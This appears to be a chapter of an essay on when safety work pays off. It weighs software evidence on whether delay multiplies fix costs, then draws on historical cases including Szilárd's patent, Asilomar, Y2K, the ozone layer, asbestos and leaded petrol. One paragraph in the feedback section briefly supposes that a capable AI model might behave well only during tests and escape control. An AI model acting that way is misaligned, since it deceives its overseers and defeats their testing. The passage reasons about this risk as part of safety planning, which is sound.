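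### Does delay always multiply the cost?

So far, the fix has cost the same no matter when it arrives. People often claim that the cost climbs steeply with delay, usually citing evidence from software. The software engineer Barry Boehm reported in 1976, and again in a 1981 textbook, that errors cost more to correct the later a project finds them. One widely copied version of his curve shows the effort of correcting a mistake in the requirements (the statement of what the software must do) rising 40-fold by the time users test the product. Another shows a rise of about 100-fold before delivery for large projects, and a much smaller rise for small ones.

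*An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell, 2001) sensibly argues that a small early mistake can affect a large amount of later work. It cites a 1988 estimate by Boehm and Philip Papaccio that requirements errors could cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct once the software was in use. For systems that combine hardware and software, such as spacecraft, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) puts the ratio at 3 to 8 in the design phase, 21 to 78 in integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. The range for operation is too wide to be of much use for planning, though it does show that some late corrections are very expensive.

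Boehm later qualified the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001), he and Victor Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive, and that they had added "often" deliberately. For small, non-critical systems, the ratio was closer to 5. Good design could also reduce the ratio in large critical systems by confining most fixes to small, self-contained parts of the program.

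Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the evidence that delayed issues are harder to resolve and found that nearly every citation led to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. The book's curve drew on large systems of the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, and the individual data points are not available. They then tested the claim on 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time to the minute and recorded the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers estimated the time per defect by dividing the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it dealt with.

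The table gives the median number of minutes per defect.

| Where the error arose | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Only one increase in the study was statistically significant. Errors from the planning stage took 8 minutes to fix in the first review and 24 in unit testing. The slowest fixes did not show explosive growth either. For requirements errors, the 90th-percentile fix time rose from 42 minutes in the first review to 126 in system testing.

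These results are strong evidence against a 40-fold or 100-fold rise during development in projects of this kind, but weaker evidence that delay makes no difference. In every row of the table, the integration-test figure is 1.4 to 2.5 times the first-review figure, and fix times varied so much that the statistical tests could easily have missed a real but modest increase.

The projects were also small and short, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method of planning and record-keeping from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which employed two of the researchers. The study did not account for the severity of defects. Most importantly for safety work, it ended at delivery, so it includes no fixes to products that customers were already using. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies found steep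 increases well before delivery, and that the new data should have shown the same. That is a good argument against Boehm's curve, but the study still does not measure the cost of fixing defects after deployment.

Other evidence is similarly divided. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2020) cites a literature survey that found only ten papers that tested whether the cost of fixing a bug grows exponentially, of which five supported the belief and five did not. In reports that Menzies and colleagues collected, engineers at Toshiba and IBM put the ratio for large projects at 137 and 117 after delivery, but did not publish their data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours to fix late.

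The pattern fits lock-in better than a general law of delay. In a small program with good tests, few parts depend on a mistake, even an old one. A spacecraft in orbit has many such parts and is also out of reach. A planner should therefore estimate the multiplier for each system by counting what would have to change along with the faulty part.

The effort is worthwhile because the multiplier can easily outweigh everything else in the calculation. Delaying the update from year 5 to year 10 reduces the harm avoided per pound by only 6 per cent if the fix costs the same in both years. If the cost rises fivefold, the reduction is 81 per cent, and if it rises a hundredfold, 99 per cent. Someone who applies Boehm's largest figure to an ordinary software fix will reject late work that is still an excellent use of money.

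### What the model leaves out

The harm each unit does can change while a product spreads. If each unit becomes twice as harmful from year 15, perhaps because newer versions are more capable, an update in that year avoids 85 per cent of all harm instead of 74 per cent. If each unit becomes half as harmful, because people have learned to handle the product, the update avoids only 59 per cent.

Owners' reactions can also make a fix less effective. Some switch it off, and if a fifth do so from the start, the update in year 10 avoids 74 per cent of the harm instead of 93 per cent. A sales rule that makes new units more expensive or less convenient gives owners a reason to keep their old ones. If they replace 1 in 25 old units a year instead of 1 in 15, the rule in year 10 avoids 59 per cent of the harm instead of 65 per cent.

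Imposing a rule too early can prevent less harm than waiting. Suppose a regulator imposes the wrong standard in year 5, and firms' investment in it delays the right one until year 15. Under an update, 74 per cent of the harm is then avoidable, compared with 93 per cent if the regulator had waited and imposed the right standard in year 10. The model also leaves out the cost of complying with the wrong standard for ten years.

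Fixes may also be partial. An update that halves the harm from every unit and takes effect in year 5 avoids about 50 per cent of the total harm, as much as a perfect update that takes effect in year 20. A team with a partial fix should usually release it and keep working on a better one, unless the first would make the second harder to introduce.

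## Cases where safety work came early or on time: nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA, Y2K and the ozone layer

Historical cases can show whether the lead times in a plan are realistic and how much early work tends to achieve. In the four cases below, people acted before most of the harm they feared had happened. The lead times differ widely, partly because some of the technologies were already in use when the first warnings came.

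| Case | First warning | First action | Wide use | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1934 | Secret patent, 1934–36; secrecy campaign, 1939–40 | First used in war in 1945 | 11 years from the patent, 6 from the campaign |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972 | Moratorium, July 1974 | Mid-1980s | About 10 years |
| Y2K | 1971 | A few organisations by 1989, most in the mid-1990s | 1960s | None before use, but up to 11 years before the deadline of January 2000 |
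| Ozone layer | 1974 | US aerosol ban, 1978; Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1950s | None, because the chemicals were already in wide use |

### Szilárd's secret patent

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, arrived in England in 1933 after escaping the Nazi persecution of Jews, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction that year. If a neutron (an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei) could make an atom release two neutrons, those could act on two more atoms, and the release of energy would multiply. He applied for a British patent in June 1934 and asked for it to be kept secret, according to Restricted Data, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein.

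Szilárd knew of no element that would behave this way. Scientists did not discover fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, until December 1938. His patent relied instead on reactions such as those between carbon and beryllium, and on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. Wellerstein concludes that the patent did not describe a bomb or really a reactor, and that people in 1934 had good reason to ignore it.

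The War Office rejected Szilárd's patent on 8 October 1935, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The Admiralty accepted it in February 1936, after he warned of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones, and it stayed secret until 1949. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* dates the first nuclear weapons to about 11 years after the patent.

Szilárd's patent achieved very little. Historians disagree about whether he wanted to hide the idea of a chain reaction or bring it to the military's attention. Katja Grace studied the case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, and found that the patent did neither (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). In 1938, after some disappointing experiments, Szilárd gave up on the chain reaction and suggested that the Admiralty withdraw the patent.

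Szilard's early thinking helped him in January 1939, when he heard about fission and saw at once what it might mean. But nobody could have aimed a secrecy campaign at the right experiments before then, so the usable lead time for secrecy was about six years rather than 11.

### The secrecy campaign of 1939–40

The next unknown was how many neutrons each fission released. Szilárd wanted to keep the answer from Germany. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs Szilárd's campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews.

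Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, first responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" In March he agreed to delay the group's papers if most of his colleagues wanted to. Under Szilárd's plan, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed to the plan, as did leading British physicists and a rival American group in Washington.

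Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to keep its fission research secret. Szilárd had written to Joliot on 2 February, but told him to expect a cable if others agreed on secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed the idea had been dropped and published their finding that fission releases neutrons. When a firm proposal reached them at the end of March, they replied that it came too late. They disliked secrecy in principle, doubted that everyone would comply, and feared losing credit and funding to competitors. They had also seen American press reports suggesting that the secret was already out.

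On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments, which began to support research. One refusal defeated the secrecy plan because only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment.

A second attempt at secrecy succeeded in 1940. Szilárd withheld a paper on reactor design, and Fermi reluctantly withheld his measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper on how a reactor could make the element later called plutonium. In June, two Berkeley physicists published a finding that pointed towards plutonium, and other scientists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before publication. Within a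 few weeks, the committee controlled everything American scientists published on fission, without a government order.

About 16 months passed between Szilárd's letter to Joliot and Breit's committee, which put his idea into practice. The main change in that time was the war. By June 1940 Germany was defeating France, and physicists who would have rejected censorship six months earlier now accepted it.

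### Whether secrecy slowed Germany

Weart argues that Fermi's carbon measurement may have been the most important secret. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Germany rejected graphite, a form of carbon, and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart suggests that the Germans might have chosen graphite if Fermi had published his measurement.

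*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) re-examines the German reports and weakens this argument. In December 1939 Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, assumed that carbon's absorption was 3.0 millibarns (a unit for how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons), the same value Fermi measured in April 1940. Publishing Fermi's measurement would have given Heisenberg a figure he had already assumed, and by February 1940 he doubted that carbon would work even at that value.

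Germany also lacked suitable graphite. Its purest industrial product contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The American graphites Fermi's team tested contained 1.4 to 3.4 parts per million. The Americans succeeded largely because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and gave its processing top wartime priority. German manufacturers had received no American coke since January 1940. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron and considered purer carbon practically impossible to make.

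The carbon secret probably made little difference, because the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle found the boron in 1941 and the army still did not change its decision. A published American figure might have encouraged German scientists to look for better graphite sooner, but Park and colleagues do not discuss secrecy. There is less evidence about Turner's plutonium paper. MIRI reports Grace's overall judgement that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed Germany in expectation, but may not have mattered much because the German project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

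In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian says the physicists' system for screening papers grew into the secrecy system of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Those who set it up had expected it to be temporary.

### Asilomar and the rules on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford University combined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer with DNA from the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria but stopped after another scientist objected (Grace, 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*).

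A year later, a new technique made such experiments much easier. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and in July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments. Everyone observed the moratorium, which lasted about seven months, until scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that research could resume under safety rules.

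The rules matched precautions to the estimated risk, using four levels that combined physical containment in the laboratory with biological containment, which used weakened bacteria that were supposed to be unable to survive outside it. The scientists deferred a small class of experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these recommendations. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded research, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily. European countries could choose between the American rules and a British set, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

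The guidelines soon looked too strict. Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued them, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months they clearly needed revision. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing them, and they stayed almost frozen for two and a half years. Fredrickson adds that the molecular biologists who drafted them should have consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was to cause an epidemic.

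A version of the NIH guidelines that allowed for regular changes took effect in January 1979, and NIH soon relaxed the rules. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), NIH lowered the containment requirements in January 1980 for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines. Most work was thus exempt within about five years of the guidelines' introduction.

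The guidelines probably prevented no disaster. Berg and Singer, two of the conference's organisers, report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Grace agrees that the feared dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. But Asilomar improved laboratory safety in general, at a time when many newcomers to the field had no training in handling microbes. It may also have helped keep Congress from legislating stricter rules.

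It is harder to know whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed. Grace also points out that the answer depends on the kind of harm. Suppose organisms escape about once a month and the precautions halve that rate. The precautions would prevent half the harm if each escape gave people a brief stomach ache, but they would delay the disaster by only about a month if the first escape would destroy civilisation.

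Precautions can be the right decision even if the danger turns out not to exist. Suppose experts in 1975 saw a 1 per cent chance of an epidemic that would cost £10 billion, and precautions would halve that chance. The precautions would then have been worth £50 million on average, even though there would probably have been no epidemic to prevent. If new evidence later reduced the chance to 0.01 per cent, they would be worth only £500,000. Asilomar's initial caution is therefore easier to defend than the long delay in relaxing the rules. A rule based on weak evidence should include a date and a procedure for revising it.

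Asilomar is also a poor example of long-range foresight. The biologist David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. They deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans from the agenda. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the meeting's legacy is its model of scientific self-regulation rather than its specific rules.

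### Y2K

Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer published a warning in 1971. The US Social Security Administration began repairs in 1989, but most large organisations started in the mid-1990s, after the consultant Peter de Jager publicised the problem in his 1993 article "Doomsday 2000".

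Y2K was unusually easy to plan for because everyone knew the deadline, engineers understood the fault, and they could test a repair by setting the clock forward on a copy of the system.

Some systems had earlier deadlines because they used future dates. A program that calculated 30-year mortgages had to handle the year 2000 by 1970. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. Engineers learned from such failures before the main deadline.

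The consultancy Gartner estimated that Y2K repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide, and the US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion. Few serious failures occurred in January 2000. A ground system that processed images from American spy satellites broke down for several days. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages, and staff wrongly told more than 150 pregnant women that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

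Critics noted that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less on Y2K repairs and also had few failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that governments had spent far too much, and that for many systems it would have been better to wait and fix whatever broke. If the repairs had prevented widespread disaster, countries and small firms that made few repairs should have suffered visibly more.

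Defenders of the work, including the British software engineer Martyn Thomas, reply that the countries that spent less were often less reliant on computers. These countries also used software that American and European suppliers had already corrected, so other people's spending protected them. Because they started late, they could copy tested methods and concentrate on the most important systems. Defenders also argue that many organisations repaired minor failures without reporting them.

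These replies explain only part of the pattern. They apply best to shared commercial software and least to programs that an organisation had written for itself, which no foreign supplier would have corrected. The evidence from low spenders suggests that much of the checking of less important systems was unnecessary. We can infer little from it about banks, power grids and hospitals, which did substantial work in most rich countries.

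Whether to repair in advance depends on what a failure costs. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 programs, of which 100 will fail, and nobody knows which. Checking and correcting them all in advance costs £1,000 per program, or £1 million in total. Waiting and repairing only the 100 that fail costs £5,000 each, or £500,000, plus the cost of the disruption. The two options cost the same if each failure causes £5,000 of disruption. It might be sensible for a library to wait, but a hospital should not. If failures happened everywhere on the same morning, repairs would take longer and cost more because every organisation would need the same engineers.

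Y2K shows that organisations can meet a hard deadline across millions of systems when they have about five years and know what to fix. How much harm this work prevented remains uncertain.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, went on sale in the early 1930s as a safe replacement for toxic refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and solvents. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone shields the Earth's surface from much of the sun's ultraviolet light.

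The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. World production fell for several years but then rose again as other uses grew. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989.

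By the definitions used earlier, the treaty was late for Antarctica, where ozone had been falling since the late 1970s, but on time for most of the world, where the worst losses were still decades away. The treaty came 13 years after the first warning, and rich countries took another nine years, until 1996, to stop nearly all production of CFCs for their own use. Developing countries had until 2010.

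### Why substitutes and later tightening mattered

Governments first restricted CFCs in spray cans, where they were easiest to replace. Spray cans could use other propellants, some of them cheaper, or a simple pump. Refrigerators, air conditioners and electronics factories had no equally convenient alternative. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in the mid-1980s. In 1986 it indicated that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them.

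Knowing roughly what could replace CFCs made the treaty easier to accept, and the treaty created the market that producers of substitutes wanted. Waiting until every substitute was ready would probably have failed, because firms had little reason to finish developing more expensive chemicals while CFCs remained legal. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The original treaty was too weak to solve the problem. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s, but these gases stay in the atmosphere for roughly 50 to 100 years. Suppose the atmosphere holds 20 years' worth of emissions and loses 1 per cent of that stock each year. The loss equals a fifth of a year's emissions, so emissions must fall by 80 per cent just to stop the stock growing. After a 50 per cent cut, the stock would still grow each year by 30 per cent of the original annual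 emissions.

Governments therefore tightened the treaty repeatedly. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer ones. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They learned from regular scientific and technical reviews how much more protection the ozone layer needed and which uses of CFCs now had substitutes. The 1987 agreement could start with an inadequate target because, unlike the first NIH guidelines, it included a way to strengthen it later.

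### How much the Montreal Protocol prevented

Atmospheric models give the clearest estimate of what would have happened without the treaty. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3 per cent a year. The simulated world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that without the treaty the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013.

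The assumption of steady growth is the weak point in the 2065 figure, since some countries would surely have restricted CFCs as damage became visible, even without a treaty. The 2013 estimate is more secure because it depends less on guesses about politics. Measurements also support the models. Atmospheric levels of ozone-destroying chlorine have fallen since the 1990s, roughly as expected.

Recovery is slow because much of the CFC already emitted is still in the atmosphere. In a 2022 scientific assessment, UN bodies and their partners expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to current policies. The Antarctic date is 92 years after the first warning and 79 years after the treaty.

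### A search for other far-sighted action

These cases are famous, so a broader search might better show how often people prepare for distant risks. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for efforts to address severe and complex problems many years ahead, without much scientific support, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether the work was succeeding. These features could make work on AI risk unlikely to succeed, so finding past efforts that succeeded despite them would be encouraging.

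Rick Korzekwa investigated 20 leads for about half an hour each, scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, and calculated a weighted average of the scores.

| Criterion | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | 20 | 45% |
| Lack of feedback | 10 | 23% |
| Complexity of the prediction | 5 | 11% |
| Novelty | 3 | 7% |
| Severity | 2 | 5% |
| Lack of wider scientific concern | 2 | 5% |
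| Solution specific to the threat | 2 | 5% |

The two benchmarks, Szilárd and Asilomar, scored 7.24 and 5.70. No lead scored higher than Szilárd. The closest was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance, at 7.11. The leads averaged 5.6, and Y2K scored 5.76. One lead, the 2006 conference on quantum-resistant encryption, has no score because 45 minutes of searching turned up too little information.

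More than half of the cases had an upper estimate above Szilárd's score, so longer research could easily change the ranking. The ranking also depends on the weights. Acting ten years ahead rather than at the last minute adds about two points to the total, which is more than the gap between Szilárd and Y2K. The scores measure how closely a case resembles the kind of foresight AI Impacts was looking for, not whether the action worked, so Szilárd's patent contributed to the top score even though it achieved almost nothing.

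The cases differed most from the usual picture of AI risk in how much feedback was available. A higher score meant less feedback, and the average was only 3.8, with no case above 7. Even efforts that at first seemed to have no feedback turned out to have some. Swiss planners preparing for an invasion could watch other countries' wars, and people preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes.

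AI Impacts offers two interpretations of this result. Feedback may be common in nearly all kinds of preparation, in which case people working on AI should expect some too. Or AI may be a rare exception, because the first serious failure to control a very capable system could be the last. The survey can't settle which is right, because it includes no case that clearly lacked feedback and so provides no evidence of how efforts without it usually turn out.

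The first reading gains some support from the cases that seemed to lack feedback until Korzekwa looked more closely. But feedback helps only if what people can observe is closely connected to the harm they fear. Earlier hurricanes are a good guide to later ones because the same physics governs both. For AI, the value of feedback depends on whether the behaviour of today's models predicts that of much more capable ones. If it does, developers can correct many mistakes before they become catastrophic. But a good record on earlier models would be much less reassuring if a more capable model would behave well only during tests. Early work should therefore include finding out which test results still hold as models improve.

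### What successful prevention hides

When prevention works, the harm never appears, so the result looks much like a false alarm. Suppose people act on 100 warnings, 20 of which concern real dangers. If their measures avert 80 per cent of the real dangers, 96 of the 100 cases end without harm. If they avert only 40 per cent, 88 do. An observer who sees one case end without harm therefore learns almost nothing about how well the measures work.

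Judging whether early action worked requires evidence about what would have happened without it, and the quality of that evidence differs greatly between the four cases. For ozone, scientists can combine well-tested chemistry with measurements of the atmosphere. For Y2K, economists can compare countries and firms that prepared to different degrees, although fixes made by some also reached others. For nuclear secrecy, historians can read captured German reports, which show what German scientists knew but not how they would have used one more published paper. For recombinant DNA, later experiments showed that there was little danger to prevent. Confidence that early action achieved its main aim should be high for ozone, moderate for Y2K and low for the other two.

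Famous cases are also not a random sample. Suppose people make 30 early efforts to prevent harm and six succeed, a success rate of 20 per cent. If historians remember five of the successes but only four of the failures, the success rate among remembered cases is 56 per cent. Selective memory can also make the success rate look too low, because people forget disasters that never happened or, as with Y2K, decide that the threat was a hoax.

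Researchers often choose cases in ways that make this problem worse. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, states that its four technologies were chosen mainly because influential people already cite them as models for AI. AI Impacts looked for cases by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a reward, all of which favour cases that somebody already finds interesting. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) found only six cases in which private groups had restrained a technology somewhat similar to AI, including Szilárd's campaign and Asilomar. When several studies draw lessons from the same two cases, their agreement adds little evidence.

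Retelling also makes people look wiser than they were. Popular accounts often trace the Manhattan Project to Szilárd and Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. In Grace's interview, Wellerstein says the letter led only to a small research committee, and the decisive push came from a British report in 1941. Similarly, Szilárd's patent looks visionary only if readers skip the parts that were wrong.

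Anyone who wants to know how often early action succeeds should therefore choose cases by a rule fixed before looking at the outcomes, such as including every chemical that a particular scientific body warned about in a given decade. Until someone does this for technologies like AI, the dates in these histories are more useful than the apparent success rate. Historians can confirm from records that Breit's committee came 16 months after Szilárd's letter to Joliot, or that the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning, even if they disagree about how much harm either prevented.

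## Cases where regulation came late: asbestos, leaded petrol and car safety

Rules on asbestos, leaded petrol and car safety came late but still prevented a lot of harm. They differ in how soon the harm stops once people stop using the product, and in whether the rules applied to products already in use.

| Case | Starting point | First binding rule | Later rule | What the later rule could not reach |
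|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Britain | Warning in 1898 | Dust control in factories, 1931 | Full ban, 1999 | People who had already breathed the dust; asbestos in buildings |
| Leaded petrol, United States | Warning in 1922 | Phase-down, 1973 | Ban for road vehicles, 1996 | Children already harmed; lead in soil |
| Three-point seat belts, United States | On sale in 1959 | Lap and shoulder belts in new cars, 1968 | First state law on wearing belts, 1984 | Old cars without belts |

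### Asbestos: a century from warning to ban

Asbestos is a fibrous, heat-resistant mineral that manufacturers put into insulation, textiles and brake linings. Its dust can scar the lungs (asbestosis) and can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year of diagnosis.

*Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), dates the first British warning to 1898, when the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient of 33 who said that the others in his workroom had all died at about 30. Murray told a government inquiry about the patient in 1906, but nobody checked the man's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. By 1918 insurers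 in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

The British government first surveyed asbestos workers at the end of the 1920s. A quarter of the 363 people examined had asbestosis, as did 66 per cent of those with 20 or more years in the job. Rules on dust followed in 1931, which was fairly early, since British asbestos imports were still far below their later peak. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the insulation workers and other users who faced the greatest danger. Inspectors brought just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

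Evidence linking asbestos to cancer came later. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked 45 of 47 mesothelioma cases to asbestos, including people who had played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease. Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, yet the Netherlands did not ban it until 1993, France until 1997 and Britain until 1999. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a ban in 1989, but a court overturned most of it in 1991. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the last type in use in the country.

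### Why people keep dying after a ban

Mesothelioma appears about 40 years after first exposure to asbestos on average, and lung cancer after 20 to 25. A ban therefore takes a long time to reduce deaths. Suppose each year of asbestos use eventually causes 1,000 deaths, spread evenly between 20 and 60 years later. If use has been steady for 60 years and stops today, 1,000 people a year will still die for the next 20 years, and the number will then fall steadily to zero over the next 40. In all, 40,000 people will die after the ban from exposure that happened before it. With steady use, this total equals the yearly number of deaths multiplied by the average delay.

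The ban saves 1,000 lives for every year of use it prevents, however late it comes. But nobody can see that benefit for 20 years, which makes the ban easy for a government to put off.

Deaths from asbestos keep rising after its use stops if use had been growing. Gee and Greenberg expected British mesothelioma deaths to peak 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the country had about 2,500 such deaths a year through most of the 2010s, more than a decade after the ban. The gap between the peaks is longer than the average delay after exposure, partly because asbestos stays in buildings and keeps releasing dust. One surgeon died of mesothelioma at 47 after working as a student and trainee, between 1966 and 1973, in a hospital whose tunnels had damaged asbestos pipe insulation.

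The long delay between exposure and disease also weakens the evidence for acting. Factories gradually became less dusty, so managers could always reply that sick workers had breathed the worse air of decades earlier. Testing whether the new conditions were safe would take another 20 to 40 years, by which time conditions would have changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Healthy survivors also misled people. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers pointed to the fit old colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party, overlooking those who had died.

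### What 28 years of delay cost the Netherlands

A 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated what the country would have saved by banning asbestos in 1965, once the evidence on mesothelioma was widely accepted, instead of in 1993. The Dutch authorities expected 52,600 victims and 67 billion guilders in costs between 1969 and 2030. The earlier ban would have prevented about 34,000 of those victims (65 per cent) and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs (61 per cent). There would still have been 18,600 victims with a 1965 ban, and each year of delay after that added about 1,200 more on average.

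These estimates of the savings are probably too high. Greenpeace is a campaigning organisation, and the figure for money saved does not appear to include the cost of substitutes. Gee and Greenberg report that substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, and for some much earlier (many American oil refineries used mineral wool in the 1940s), so a complete ban in 1965 would have been difficult for some users. But the broad conclusion would hold even if the true saving was only half as big, because the delay would still have led to 17,000 more victims.

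The dates of the asbestos bans also make effective action look later than it was. Imports into the European Union stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980 but had fallen to 100,000 by 1993, so most bans removed only about the last eighth of use. For the asbestos already in buildings, the useful late measures were rules on who could remove it and how. Careless removal releases fibres and can do more harm than leaving sound material in place until demolition.

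### Leaded petrol: an early warning and a missed study

In the early 1920s General Motors found that a lead compound, tetraethyl lead, stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too soon. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how quickly warnings followed. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. About a dozen workers who made the compound then died of lead poisoning, and the government called a conference in May 1925. At the conference, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that conditions would worsen so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed.

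The manufacturer suspended sales while a government committee investigated. The committee studied 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers over seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and urged the government to keep investigating. The government never did, and for the next 40 years the companies that sold the additive paid for all the research on it.

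In 1925 few users of leaded petrol would have had to switch, and petrol blended with alcohol was a known, though more expensive, alternative. It is debatable whether the evidence at the time justified a ban. The case for the follow-up study is much stronger, because it would have cost very little and could have brought the restrictions forward by decades.

The phase-down of lead in petrol began for two reasons. Researchers were finding that lead harmed children at levels once thought safe, and carmakers needed catalytic converters, which lead ruins, to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970. The EPA ordered refiners in 1973 to cut the lead in petrol, and the industry delayed the order in court until 1976.

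### What stopped quickly and what stayed

After refiners cut the lead in petrol, lead levels in air, blood, hair and soil fell at very different speeds. Needleman and Gee give figures for air and blood. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (Cerling, Fernandez and Smith, 2026) compares old and new hair from people in the Salt Lake City area. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* covers surveys of soil in New Orleans.

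| Where the lead was | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Air in Philadelphia | 1.3–1.6 micrograms per cubic metre in 1977 | 0.3–0.4 in 1980 |
| Average American's blood | 1976 level | 37% lower in 1980 |
| Hair, Salt Lake City area | 50 parts per million in the 1970s | 10 in the 1990s, 0.5 after 2020 |
| Soil in New Orleans | 99 milligrams per kilogram | 54 about 15 years later |

Blood lead fell fast partly because a fuel rule affects cars already on the road the next time their owners fill up. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half and blood lead fell by 37 per cent. If nothing else had changed, this would mean that petrol had supplied about three-quarters of the lead in people's blood. The true share was probably lower, because people were also taking in less lead from other sources.

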